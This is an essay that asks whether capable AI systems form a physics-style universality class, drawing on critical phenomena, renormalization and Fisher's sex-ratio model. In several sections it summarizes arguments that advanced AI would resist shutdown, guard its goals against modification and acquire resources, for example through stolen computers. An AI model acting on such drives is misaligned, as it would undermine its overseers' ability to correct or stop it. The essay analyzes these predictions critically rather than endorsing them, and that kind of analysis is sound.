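# Universality-class explanations and whether capable AI systems behave alike regardless of architecture

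## The question and the terms it needs

In physics, a universality class is a set of systems that differ in their small-scale details but share the same large-scale behavior. In the standard example, some fluids and some magnets follow the same laws, with the same exponents, near a critical point, even though their molecules and atoms have little in common. A critical point is the temperature and pressure, or other settings, at which two phases of a system become indistinguishable. Physicists explain the agreement with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly averages over small-scale detail and tracks which parameters still matter. So someone can learn how a real fluid behaves near its critical point by studying a crude model of a magnet, a grid of arrows that point up or down.

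A similar question arises about AI. Much of the theory of advanced AI concerns idealized agents, which are mathematical models of perfectly consistent or optimal decision-makers. The systems that companies build are neural networks, which learn their behavior from large amounts of data rather than follow decision rules written in advance. If sufficiently capable AI systems form a universality class, we could use the theory to understand the networks even though they work very differently inside from idealized agents.

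### What the theory predicts, and why critics doubt it

In the classical ideal, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines it, an agent is rational if it acts as though it has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and preferences, in the form of numbers called utilities, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This is the action a for which the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes is largest, where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome.

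Theorists have drawn two predictions from this picture. One is coherence, the consistency of an agent's choices with one set of goals. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and who will pay a penny for each improvement, will have the original drink back after three swaps and be three pennies poorer. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky infers that strong and general optimization should remove any such flaw that a human could predict. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) draws a weaker conclusion from the same arguments, which is that they suggest some pressure toward coherence in systems that are already slightly goal-directed but do not imply that advanced AI must be coherent.

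The other prediction is power-seeking, which means acting to gain resources, keep options open or avoid shutdown because this serves many different goals. A program that proves theorems and one that sells shoes would both do better with more computers and worse if someone switched them off. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) instead derives power-seeking from an ideal agent's drive to reduce its uncertainty and keep a wide range of actions available. But that result assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and that its hypotheses already include its actual environment.

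Critics attack assumptions like these. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay from the AI safety forums, argues that no human or other animal has the coherence of an expected-utility maximizer, that deep learning is unlikely to produce it, and that most safety work on such agents will therefore be useless for real systems. Dario Amodei, who co-founded and runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a related complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He says the theory assumes that an AI model cleanly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they learn from. Amodei still takes the danger seriously, because he expects some fraction of the strange behaviors in AI models to be coherent and persistent, and observes that coherence over long tasks rises as systems become more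 capable.

### The universality reply

A defender of the theory could try to make the idealized agent more realistic. Physics suggests a different answer, which leaves the agent as it is:

1. Some large-scale behavior does not depend on most of the small-scale detail of the system that shows it.
2. Once AI systems are capable enough, their architecture may be detail of this kind where coherence and power-seeking are concerned.
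3. The idealized agent belongs to the same class as those capable systems.
4. A model can explain the behavior of any system in its class, whether or not it resembles that system.
5. Therefore the idealized agent may explain coherence and power-seeking in trained neural networks that it does not resemble.

If this analogy works, critics can't object merely by observing that neural networks are not built like expected-utility maximizers. Water is not a grid of arrows either, yet such a grid can model some of its behavior. Critics would need to identify a difference that matters. Defenders have more to prove, though, because physicists justified ignoring detail through calculation and measurement, for particular systems and quantities. Their success doesn't justify ignoring detail in general.

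Premise 2 is an empirical conjecture, and most of the evidence about AI bears on it. Premise 3 is easier to overlook. If every capable AI system acted like a conscientious office worker, with modest ambitions and occasional confusion, architecture would be irrelevant and the systems would form a class, but the expected-utility maximizer would not belong to it. The reply therefore needs evidence both that capable systems behave alike and that the maximizer belongs to their class. Premise 4 is a claim in the philosophy of science, and its best-known defenders are Robert Batterman and Collin Rice.

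### What the terms mean

A capable optimizer is a system that reliably brings about specified outcomes across many environments, however it works inside. The definition leaves internal workings open to avoid assuming the conclusion. Thane Ruthenis, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that the theory concerns systems that can quietly plan toward real-world outcomes, that humans and some human collectives are the only known examples, and that the language models of the time do not belong to this class. A theorist may restrict the class this way, but if a system belongs only when it pursues outcomes as the theory describes, no capable but incoherent system could count against the theory. Membership needs a test that one can apply before looking at coherence or power-seeking.

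Coherence can be measured in several ways, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. A language model might give consistent answers to many questions about its preferences and still lose track of what it is doing during a week-long task. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith requires something closer to the ability to stay on task. The system's later behavior must be consistent enough to carry out the plan it chose earlier.

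Carlsmith's essay also sets out conditions that must hold before a capable system seeks power. The system must act on plans, and its planning must include options for gaining power. It must care about outcomes over a period long enough to gain power and then use it; a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from stolen computers. Seeking power must also look worthwhile to the system, given the chance of failure, its aversion to the necessary steps and the value of simply doing its job. Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce the planning and the concern for outcomes, or something close to them, but is much less sure that the incentives will favor seeking power. On a universality reading, which is not Carlsmith's own, time horizon and available options may be variables that matter however capable the system is.

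Architecture means the structural design of an AI system, as distinct from its data and training. Examples are the transformer, used in most language models, and the convolutional network, common in image recognition. Post-training is the training that comes after a language model has learned to predict text, and it shapes how the model acts. Amodei's essay describes post-training as mostly selecting among personas the model already has, and adds that it can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from its goals alone. If so, post-training could make two networks with the same architecture differ in the behavior in question.

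### Explaining without being approximately true

Every science uses models known to be false in some ways, and the reasons for using them vary. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) classifies these reasons in a taxonomy that many philosophers now use. Galilean idealization distorts a system to make the mathematics manageable, as when a physicist leaves out friction, intending to add it later. Minimalist idealization keeps only the few factors that make a difference to the behavior being studied. Multiple-models idealization uses several incompatible models because no single one serves every purpose, as in weather forecasting. Each kind has its own justification (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, 2014, *Idealization*), so a reason for accepting one distortion may not apply to another.

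To call a model approximately true is usually to claim that its distortions are small or that a scientist could remove them without much change. Rice, in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, describes this common defense: the false assumptions do no harm because correcting them would barely alter the predictions. Applied to AI, the defense would require trained networks to be nearly expected-utility maximizers, with a few errors, which the critics deny. A universality claim does not require this. The model may be wrong about nearly everything inside the system, provided that someone can show why those things do not affect the behavior of interest. This is close to minimalist idealization, except that one must demonstrate, rather than assume, that what the model leaves out is irrelevant.

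Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that philosophers have set too strict a standard for checking an idealization against more realistic theories, and they identify looser procedures that physicists use. A defender of idealized agents might use one of these procedures without correcting the whole model or proving universality.

Some theorists justify using an idealized agent differently, by treating it as a limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) does this with AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and obtains the highest possible expected reward averaged over all of them. No computer can run AIXI, and the paper acknowledges a significant gap between it and current practice. AIXI sets an upper limit on one measure of intelligence, but that limit does not determine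 how less capable systems behave. One could argue that systems will come to resemble AIXI as they approach it, but that argument gets stronger only as the resemblance grows. Universality explanations don't need such a resemblance, since a grid of arrows can predict how a fluid behaves near its critical point even though the fluid never turns into a grid.

### Four questions to put to any claimed class

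Anyone who says that some systems form a universality class owes answers to four questions:

1. Which systems belong to the class?
2. What behavior do they share?
3. Which details has someone shown not to matter?
4. Which variables do matter?

Household clocks show why the last two are necessary. A pendulum clock, a quartz clock and a phone all read ten past four, although their workings are entirely different. The agreement comes from a common source, since somebody set the first two by the phone on Sunday. It doesn't show that workings make no difference to how clocks keep time. After six months without adjustment the clocks disagree, and how far each has drifted depends on its workings. The pendulum clock, for instance, loses time in a warm hall because its rod lengthens.

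If the pendulum's bob is replaced with one twice as heavy and the effective length stays the same, the clock still runs at the same rate for small swings. This is because doubling the mass doubles both the pull of gravity on the bob and its resistance to being moved. Mass therefore cancels out of the equation, and the time for one full swing is 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the strength of gravity. This answers all four questions. The systems are pendulums making small swings, the shared behavior is the time per swing, mass can be shown not to matter, and length and gravity do matter. Pendulums are not a universality class in the physicist's sense, since nobody has to average over small-scale detail to get the result. But they show what it takes to establish that a detail is irrelevant, and a row of clocks that happen to agree is not enough.

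### Independence from goals, architecture and training

Three claims often travel together in discussions of advanced AI, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

Independence from goals means that agents with very different aims would behave alike in some respect. This is the core of the usual argument that AI agents will seek power, and researchers can test it or prove theorems about it while holding the agent's design fixed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a general version of the claim but notes that it predicts nothing in the many situations where no option gives more power than the others in any relevant sense. It predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

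A behavior is independent of architecture if systems with different designs share it when their task and training are roughly the same. Some agreement of this kind exists, but it can be limited to ordinary inputs, with architecture affecting behavior on others. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the pixels can make a classifier report a toaster where a person still sees an apple. Researchers then built classifiers that had to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions, and these were much harder to fool. When they altered an image of a cloud until such a classifier labeled it a mountain, the image also looked more like a mountain to people. The post concludes that humanlike visual categories depend on the architecture having some constraint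 like this.

Independence from training, the boldest of the three claims, would mean that systems with different data, objectives and post-training still end up alike. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a small counterexample to any unrestricted version of this claim. A classifier that learns only to match the probabilities in its data has no goal in the relevant sense, but one whose training counts errors on one category double has a preference, even though both could have the same architecture.

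Omohundro claims the first two kinds of independence, since he writes about systems of any design and warns that harmless goals are no protection. He does not claim the third. He writes that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open that the right training or design could remove them. Much of the dispute is about how easily post-training can do this.

### Who has raised the question

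Several authors have come close to asking whether capable AI systems form a universality class. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), says that agency is "substrate-independent", like computation, so theorists can study it without experimenting on existing models. A reply beneath the essay objects that someone must still find out how far humans and current AI models fit the theory, and that many intuitive ideas have never been formalized the way computation was. The objection is fair, because a universality argument has to establish independence from substrate, and Altair assumes it.

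In the master's thesis *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, Giuffrida (2026) asks whether all adaptive cognitive agents share universal patterns of behavior regardless of substrate or architecture. Others make narrower claims, about concepts or learning rather than behavior. The researcher John Wentworth proposes that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on roughly the same abstract concepts, and Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, report that some features of how networks learn persist across architectures once the models are flexible enough. Two systems could share every concept, including the concept of power, while only one of them seeks power.

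No one appears to have published a full defense of the universality reply with coherence and power-seeking as the shared behavior. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) come closest in the vocabulary of physics. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, they ask whether a finite number of relevant directions could support claims about whole classes of AI behavior, and they see no fundamental reason why neural networks must have the structure that produces universality in physics.

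## Fluids and magnets near the critical point

A sealed tube of carbon dioxide can hold liquid at the bottom and vapor above it. As the tube warms, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapor denser. If the tube contains the right amount, the two reach the same density at about 31 °C and the surface between them disappears. This is carbon dioxide's critical point. Other fluids reach theirs at very different temperatures. *Idealizations and Analogies* (Rodriguez, 2021) gives 17 °C for xenon and −229 °C for neon.

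In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim compared eight substances: neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane. He divided each temperature by the substance's critical temperature and each density by its critical density, and the measurements fell close to a single curve. *Law of corresponding states*, a lecture note, gives the formula. With T and ρ standing for the rescaled temperature and density,

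ρ(liquid) − ρ(vapor) ≈ 3.5 × (1 − T)^(1/3).

One percent below the critical temperature, the two densities therefore differ by about 75% of the critical density, in neon and methane alike.

Van der Waals's older theory had already predicted that fluids would behave alike. His equation has two constants that vary from fluid to fluid, one for the attraction between molecules and one for their size. If one divides pressure, volume and temperature by their critical values, both constants drop out and the equation gives the same curve for every fluid, but the curve is wrong. Near the critical point, it makes the density difference proportional to the square root of 1 − T. At 1% below the critical temperature, this gives a difference of 40% of the critical density, while Guggenheim's formula gives 75%. Testing only whether fluids behave alike would not have revealed this error.

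The power in such a formula is the critical exponent β, which measures how fast the difference between the phases disappears. If a fluid moves a thousand times closer to its critical temperature, the density difference shrinks tenfold when β is 1/3 and about thirtyfold when β is 1/2.

Fluids share this exponent with some solids. In a uniaxial magnet, the atoms' magnetic moments point one way or the other along a single axis, and the magnetization disappears when the magnet reaches a certain temperature. Rodriguez gives β ≈ 0.33 for such magnets, for fluids, and for alloys in which two metals lose their regular alternating arrangement. The quantity that disappears is the magnetization in the magnets, a density difference in the fluids, and the pattern of atoms in the alloys.

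### How closely the numbers agree

The grid of up-and-down arrows is called the Ising model. Neighboring arrows have lower energy when they point the same way, and heat disrupts this alignment. The model describes magnets poorly, and Rodriguez notes that it contradicts what physicists later learned about the quantum origin of magnetism.

*Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) computes two exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model very precisely using the conformal bootstrap, a method that rules out values inconsistent with the symmetries of a critical point. The exponent ν = 0.629971 measures how fast the correlation length, the distance over which arrows tend to agree, grows near the critical point. The exponent η = 0.036298 describes how agreement fades with distance at the critical point. A standard relation, β = ν(1 + η)/2, then gives β =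 0.3264.

Mean-field theory simplifies the problem by replacing each arrow's neighbors with the average of the whole grid. Van der Waals's equation treats molecules similarly, and both give a critical exponent of 1/2.

| Model or material | β |
|---|---|
| Mean-field theory, in any number of dimensions | 0.5 |
| Ising model, two dimensions | 0.125 |
| Ising model, three dimensions | 0.3264 |
| XY model (arrows free to turn in a plane), three dimensions | 0.3486 |
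| Simple fluids, two measurements | 0.324 ± 0.002 and 0.341 ± 0.002 |

Measurements on fluids clearly rule out mean-field theory, but they distinguish the Ising model less well from classes with similar exponents. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* collects the two measurements in the last row, the second of which is closer to the XY value than to the Ising value. The paper treats this as a small discrepancy within substantial agreement, which is reasonable given how many other exponents and materials fit. Still, *Conformal bootstrap* (2025), a history of the method, calls the experimental accuracy "not outstanding", with measurements on fluids, mixtures and magnets together giving ν = 0.63 ± 0.01 and η = 0.04 ± 0.01. An exponent of "about a third" would not be enough to assign a material to a class without a theory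 of which classes exist.

The theoretical side is firmer, and part of it has now been proved. *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (Reehorst, 2026) uses machine-checked certificates to prove that, under stated assumptions believed to single out the Ising critical point, ν lies between 0.565 and 0.690 and η between 0.011 and 0.080. By the relation above, β then lies between about 0.29 and 0.37, which excludes the mean-field value.

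Rodriguez separates two questions. The first is why xenon has β ≈ 0.33. A physicist can answer that xenon belongs to a class whose members all have that exponent, but this takes the class for granted as an observed regularity. The second is why such a class exists, which nobody could explain in general until Kenneth Wilson and others developed the renormalization group around 1970.

### How averaging removes detail

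Good (2008), in *A Simple Model's Best Hope*, describes the procedure for a two-dimensional grid of arrows:

1. Divide the grid into blocks of three by three, and replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of its nine arrows point.
2. Shrink the picture by a factor of three, so that the new arrows are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Work out what interactions among the new arrows would produce the statistics they now have. The strengths usually change, and interactions that the original model lacked may appear.
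4. Repeat.

Each possible set of interaction strengths is a point in an abstract space of models, and each round moves the model to another point. At a fixed point the strengths no longer change, so the correlation length doesn't change either. Since every round divides that length by three, it must be either zero or infinite. At a critical fixed point it is infinite, and the model has patches of agreement of every size.

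When a model starts close to this fixed point, some of its departures from it grow with each round, and the variables that describe them are called relevant. Other departures shrink, and their variables are called irrelevant. For the three-dimensional Ising model, a round that doubles the block length multiplies a small departure from the critical temperature by about 3 and the slowest-shrinking irrelevant variable by about 0.56. After ten rounds, the temperature departure has grown by a factor of about 60,000, and the irrelevant variable has shrunk to about a three-hundredth of its original size. By then, two materials with different molecular forces have nearly the same description, apart from how far each started from its critical point.

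The exponents come from the growth rates. If a magnet is one part in 59,049 away from its critical temperature, ten rounds of tripling bring that departure up to 1, since 3^10 = 59,049. The correlation length is then roughly one arrow spacing. Each round halved it, so it started at about 2^10, or 1,024, spacings. In general, the correlation length varies as the departure raised to the power −ν, where ν = log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. The calculation uses only the factor of 3, which is a property of the fixed point. Every system that flows to the same fixed point therefore has the same ν, though the length in nanometers still depends on the material.

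Magnets of this kind have two relevant variables, temperature and external magnetic field. In a fluid, temperature and pressure play the corresponding roles. Because there are two relevant variables, only two of the exponents are independent. The others follow from equations such as α + 2β + γ = 2, where α is the exponent of the heat capacity and γ, in a fluid, is that of the compressibility. For the same reason, an experimenter must adjust two settings to reach the critical point. The irrelevant variables need no tuning because averaging removes their effects.

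### The central limit theorem as a small example

For a real magnet, the third step is hard and usually requires approximation. Sums of random numbers are a case easy enough to do by hand. Take two independent copies of a random quantity, add them, and divide by the square root of 2. Adding corresponds to averaging over a block, and dividing corresponds to rescaling.

A distribution's shape can be described by numbers called cumulants. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness and the fourth measures the weight of the tails. The cumulants of independent quantities add, so adding two independent copies of a quantity doubles every cumulant. Dividing the sum by √2 then divides its k-th cumulant by 2^(k/2). Together the two steps multiply the k-th cumulant by 2^(1−k/2), a rule that *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation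 Transformations* (2025) derives formally. Applying both steps once therefore multiplies the mean by about 1.41, leaves the variance unchanged, multiplies the third cumulant by about 0.71 and halves the fourth.

The waiting time for a radioactive decay, for instance, follows an exponential distribution. With a mean of 1, it has a variance of 1 and a skewness (the third cumulant, once the variance is 1) of 2, because a few waits are very long. Six rounds combine 64 such times, which reduces the skewness to 2/8 = 0.25 and raises the mean to 8. With further rounds, every cumulant above the second approaches zero, leaving a bell curve. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, a 2015 thesis, accordingly calls the higher cumulants irrelevant. The mean is relevant and has to be subtracted first to reach the fixed point, much as an experimenter has to set the temperature. The variance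 stays the same, and physicists call such a variable marginal. Each variance has its own fixed point, a bell curve of that width.

So many different distributions end up as the same curve, and we can say exactly what happened to their differences. The result has conditions, though, and the rule for the second cumulant doesn't apply if the variance is infinite, as with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. The average of two Cauchy quantities has the same distribution as one of them, so dividing their sum by 2 rather than √2 leaves the distribution unchanged. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010) show in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* that changing the divisor in this way produces a family of other fixed points, the Lévy stable laws, and examine which distributions each one attracts. The classes differ in their rare extremes, so someone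 who sampled only moderate values could easily mistake a member of one class for a member of another.

Whether sums of variables follow a bell curve also depends on how independent the variables are. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) analyzes a model whose variables interact in a hierarchy of blocks. At the model's critical temperature, the variables are correlated at every scale, so the variance of the rescaled sums diverges and the bell curve no longer describes the sums. A different rescaling then gives a different limit. A magnet at its critical point also has correlations at every scale, which is why its exponents need a separate theory.

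### What decides membership

Three properties usually determine the class: the number of spatial dimensions, the symmetry of the quantity that disappears at the transition, and the range of the forces. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) recounts how a group at King's College London found that the number of dimensions affects the exponents strongly, while the geometry of the grid matters much less. The quantity that disappears is a single number, positive or negative, in an Ising magnet, but in superfluid helium it is like an arrow that can turn through a full circle. Magnetic forces between distant atoms can take a magnet out of the Ising class even though each atom's magnetic moment still points only up or down.

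It is hard to guess in advance which differences between systems will matter. One model is a grid of clock hands that can point only in q evenly spaced directions. With four directions, it is equivalent to two independent Ising models. With five, according to simulations reviewed in *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling* (Hasenbusch, 2025), it behaves at its critical point as though the hands could point anywhere, so it belongs to the XY class. Adding a sixth direction does not change the class. The restriction to five directions is irrelevant only near the critical point. Well below the critical temperature, the magnetization must settle on one of the five directions, whereas it could point anywhere if the hands turned freely.

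Fluids and magnets in the same universality class also differ in symmetry. Flipping every arrow in the Ising model leaves the model unchanged, so its up and down phases are mirror images and their magnetizations always average to zero. Liquid and vapor have no such symmetry. In Guggenheim's data, the average of their densities rises steadily as the fluid cools below its critical point. This asymmetry doesn't alter β, but *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, a long review, notes that it gives fluids singular behavior that the Ising model lacks, for example in that average density.

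Reehorst points out that nobody has proved that only one critical theory satisfies the assumptions that define the Ising class, and that the belief that only one does rests on renormalization arguments. According to *Conformal bootstrap*, any others might be harder to produce in a laboratory, which would explain why no one has seen them, and physicists would need a further variable to tell them apart. So many magnets and fluids agree that the missing proof is unlikely to matter for known materials, though their agreement doesn't prove that there is only one such theory.

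### Exponents that drift and a measurement that does not fit

In 1971 Rodney Baxter exactly solved a model in which dimension, symmetry and range do not fix the exponents. The model is a square grid with an arrow on every edge. An even number of arrows must point into each corner, which leaves eight possible arrangements around a corner. In this eight-vertex model, β varies continuously with the strength of the interactions. Leo Kadanoff and Franz Wegner showed that the model is equivalent to two coupled Ising grids. When the coupling is zero, β has the two-dimensional Ising value of 1/8, and it moves away from that value as the coupling changes.

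Renormalization accounts for this because the coupling is marginal, meaning that averaging neither amplifies nor removes it. The model therefore has a continuous line of fixed points instead of one. The ratio β/ν stays at 1/8 all along the line, but β itself varies, so a physicist who knew only the usual list of three properties would have wrongly predicted a fixed β. Such lists summarize what calculations have found for many models, and a new kind of model may need its own calculation.

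For superfluid helium, the calculated and measured exponents disagree. Liquid helium begins to flow without friction when it cools to about 2.2 kelvin, and theory places this transition in the three-dimensional XY class. Helium is an unusually good test case because it can be measured very close to the transition. On Earth, gravity makes a fluid denser at the bottom and stops its fluctuations from growing indefinitely, which keeps most experiments at least one part in ten thousand away from the critical temperature. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (Chester, Landry and colleagues, 2019) describes how a 1992 experiment aboard the space shuttle Columbia got within about five parts in a billion.

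The final analysis of that experiment gave ν = 0.6709 ± 0.0001. Chester and colleagues calculated 0.67175 ± 0.00010 with the bootstrap, and Hasenbusch's simulations gave 0.671718 ± 0.000023. Both values exceed the measured one by only about a tenth of a percent, but that is eight times the experimental error.

One possible explanation is that helium does not belong to the XY class, but *Precision calculation of critical exponents in the O(N) universality classes* (2020) argues that this is implausible. Theories with the right kind of scale invariance are typically isolated rather than part of a continuum, so there would have to be another one that agrees with the XY theory to three digits. Chester and colleagues also note that the arrow's freedom to turn corresponds to an exact symmetry of the fluid's quantum state, which supports helium's membership in the XY class.

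The other explanation is an error in the measurement or its analysis, which is plausible because reanalysis has already changed the result substantially. The experimenters measured heat capacity and converted its exponent α into ν. *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity* reports α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003, whereas an earlier analysis of the same flight gave −0.0105 ± 0.0004. The difference is more than five times the earlier stated error. Campostrini, Hasenbusch and colleagues calculate −0.0151 in *The critical exponents of the superfluid transition in 4He*, so a second shift of about the same size in the same direction would bring the experiment into line. The experimenters had to fit several correction terms along with α because they took their data at a finite distance from the transition. A 1984 experiment that measured how much of the helium was superfluid found ν = 0.6717 ± 0.0004,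 which matches the calculations.

On balance, the evidence favors an experimental error. Simulation and bootstrap both describe the XY model, so their agreement is good evidence about that model but no evidence that helium belongs to its universality class. Hasenbusch suggests reanalyzing the data or repeating the experiment, and only work of that kind can settle the matter.

Other experiments also face the practical problem of deciding how close to the critical point is close enough. *Observation of universal non-Gaussian statistics of the order parameter* (2025) reports measurements of β at another transition that should belong to the XY class. When the experimenters used all their data, β was slightly off. It agreed with theory when they dropped the data farthest from the transition, but disagreed again when they dropped still more, probably because the remaining range was too narrow to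 fit. Having a predicted value to compare with helped them judge where the critical region began. Without one, it would be tempting to choose whichever range gave the neatest result.

### Whether the explanation needs infinite systems

Strictly speaking, a finite grid of arrows has no critical point. Any average over the grid is calculated from finite sums of smooth functions of temperature, so it can't jump or become infinite. The usual explanation therefore starts with an infinite grid and lets the number of averaging rounds go to infinity. Every real magnet is finite, and philosophers disagree about what that implies for the explanation.

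Batterman holds that the limiting procedure itself explains universality, because it shows that the details do not matter. Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger reply that a model explains through features it shares with the real systems, and that its distortions do not contribute to the explanation. Rodriguez partly defends Batterman's emphasis but sets aside whether one could in principle do without infinity. *Explaining universality* (2021) argues that one could. It explains universality by a property of the renormalization procedure that it calls linearization*, and offers a proof to support the view that infinite systems are dispensable. Whether any of these explanations counts as causal is also disputed.

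Physicists' work with finite systems seems to favor the view that infinity is dispensable. Hasenbusch's largest grids are 200 arrows wide. Theory predicts that the leading error due to finite size falls as the width raised to the power −0.79, so doubling the width removes about 42% of it, and Hasenbusch chose a version of the model in which this error nearly vanishes. The infinite system is a reference point, and physicists can use the theory to estimate how far a given finite system is from it. Similarly, the sum of 64 waiting times differs from a bell curve by a known amount. Its skewness is 0.25, and four times as many terms would halve it.

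The claim that AI systems behave alike once they are "sufficiently capable" also refers to a limit, since every actual system has finite capability. If Batterman is right, defenders of the claim need a procedure that makes differences of architecture drop out as capability rises. If Lange and Reutlinger are right, defenders need a feature that trained networks and idealized agents both have. In either case, they must also say how quickly behavior converges as capability rises, because otherwise they can dismiss any incoherent system as not yet capable enough. They might propose, for example, that the proportion of inconsistent choices halves with every tenfold increase in some independent measure of capability, whatever the architecture. A family of models whose inconsistency leveled off would then be evidence against the claim.

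It is also unclear what capability should correspond to in the physics. Averaging over blocks changes only the description of a magnet, whereas making an AI system more capable changes the system itself. Capability might be more like closeness to the critical temperature. In that case it would be a relevant variable, and other relevant variables, perhaps including the training objective, might also need particular values before the shared behavior appeared. Physicists have applied renormalization to neural networks, but that does not by itself provide a way to average over the details behind a network's choices.

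Some shared behavior appears only over a middle range of scales and disappears in the large-scale limit. Bar-Yam (2016), in *Universality*, gives the example of spots and stripes on animal skins, which the same mathematics can describe across species with different underlying chemistry. From far enough away, every such pattern looks gray. If coherence or power-seeking were like this, moderately capable AI systems could closely resemble one another and still be a poor guide to the behavior of much more capable systems.

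## How minimal models of fluids and sex ratios explain

Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that the kind of explanation physicists give near a critical point also works far from one. Their minimal models are highly simplified, and explain real systems because they belong to the same universality class. Their two examples are a crude model of flowing fluids and Ronald Fisher's model of why so many species produce equal numbers of each sex. The sex-ratio model is the closer precedent for AI because natural selection is a kind of optimization.

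### Particles hopping on a grid

The fluid model is a lattice gas automaton, and Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, describes how it works. Particles sit on the points of a hexagonal grid, each with one of six directions of motion. At every tick of the clock, two things happen:

1. Each particle moves one step in its direction.
2. If particles collide and their momenta add up to zero, their directions turn by 60 degrees.

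When one particle heading east meets another heading west, both leave along a different line of the grid, still in opposite directions, so there are still two particles and their momenta still add up to zero. With thousands of particles and many steps, the motion averaged over patches of the grid looks very much like that of a real fluid. In a pipe, for example, the momentum across the pipe follows a parabola, greatest in the middle and zero at the walls, as in a slow, smooth flow of water.

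Engineers calculate such flows with the Navier–Stokes equations, which include the fluid's density and viscosity but nothing about its molecules. The lattice gas doesn't represent molecules realistically either, since real molecules move at many speeds and in any direction, and attract one another at a distance.

Batterman and Rice point to three features that the lattice gas shares with the fluids it models. Each particle responds only to others nearby (locality), the number of particles and their total momentum stay the same (conservation), and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction (symmetry). They say renormalization shows that the remaining details make no difference, because repeated averaging takes all these systems to the same fixed point.

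Symmetry is the easiest of the three to lose. On a square grid, similar rules still act locally and conserve particles and momentum, but the averaged flow depends on its angle to the grid and does not obey the Navier–Stokes equations. Some real liquids also lack the necessary symmetry. Povich's example is a liquid crystal whose rod-shaped molecules give it a preferred direction, so physicists have to add terms to the equations. Molecular shape is therefore irrelevant only among fluids with no preferred direction.

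Many philosophers would say that the lattice gas explains because it gets these three features right. Batterman and Rice call this a "common features" account and reject it. They distinguish how accurate a model must be from what makes it explanatory, and say that a list of shared features leaves three questions open:

- Why are these features necessary for the behavior?
- Why do the other differences between the systems not matter?
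- Why do such different systems have these features in common?

In their view, the model explains because there is a story that answers these questions.

### Why sons and daughters are equally common

Fisher published his argument in 1930, and *Extraordinary sex ratios* (Hamilton, 1967) restates it step by step. Suppose fewer males than females are born. A newborn male then has better mating prospects than a newborn female and can expect more offspring. Parents with genes that tend to produce sons therefore have more grandchildren than average, and those genes spread. As male births become more common, the advantage of producing sons shrinks, and it disappears when the ratio reaches one to one. The same reasoning applies if females are the rarer sex.

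The argument works because every animal has one father and one mother. If 100 males and 300 females produce 1,200 young, the males average 12 each and the females 4. A parent who has a son instead of a daughter can expect three times as many grandchildren from that child.

This calculation leaves out much of biology. Hamilton notes that it holds whatever mechanism determines sex. It also ignores how evenly males share the matings. If one male in ten fathers all the young, a son has a nine-in-ten chance of leaving no offspring and a one-in-ten chance of leaving ten times the average. His expected number of offspring is the same as if every male bred equally, so the prediction doesn't change.

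If sons take more food to raise than daughters, selection equalizes the total resources that parents put into each sex rather than the numbers. If C_M is the resources needed to raise a son and C_F those needed to raise a daughter, the share of males is C_F/(C_M + C_F). When a son takes twice as much as a daughter, one offspring in three is male. Povich's formula has C_M in the numerator, which gives the share of females instead. Batterman and Rice say that populations with equal numbers of each sex share a "linear substitution cost", which Povich takes to mean that a son and a daughter need the same resources on average.

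When the sex ratio is one to one, sons and daughters produce equally many grandchildren on average, so a mother in a large population who has only sons does as well as any other. The model predicts the ratio for a population but not for each family, so the members of this class are populations. Someone who claims that capable AI systems form a class should likewise say whether every system shows the shared behavior or it appears only in the average over many training runs.

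Batterman and Rice assume that something like renormalization would show that other differences among species are irrelevant. Povich points out that they never say what this method would be in biology. Biologists may not need one, because the mechanism of sex determination never enters the calculation of expected grandchildren, much as a pendulum's mass cancels out of the formula for its period. A defender of idealized agents could hope for a similar result showing that architecture is irrelevant.

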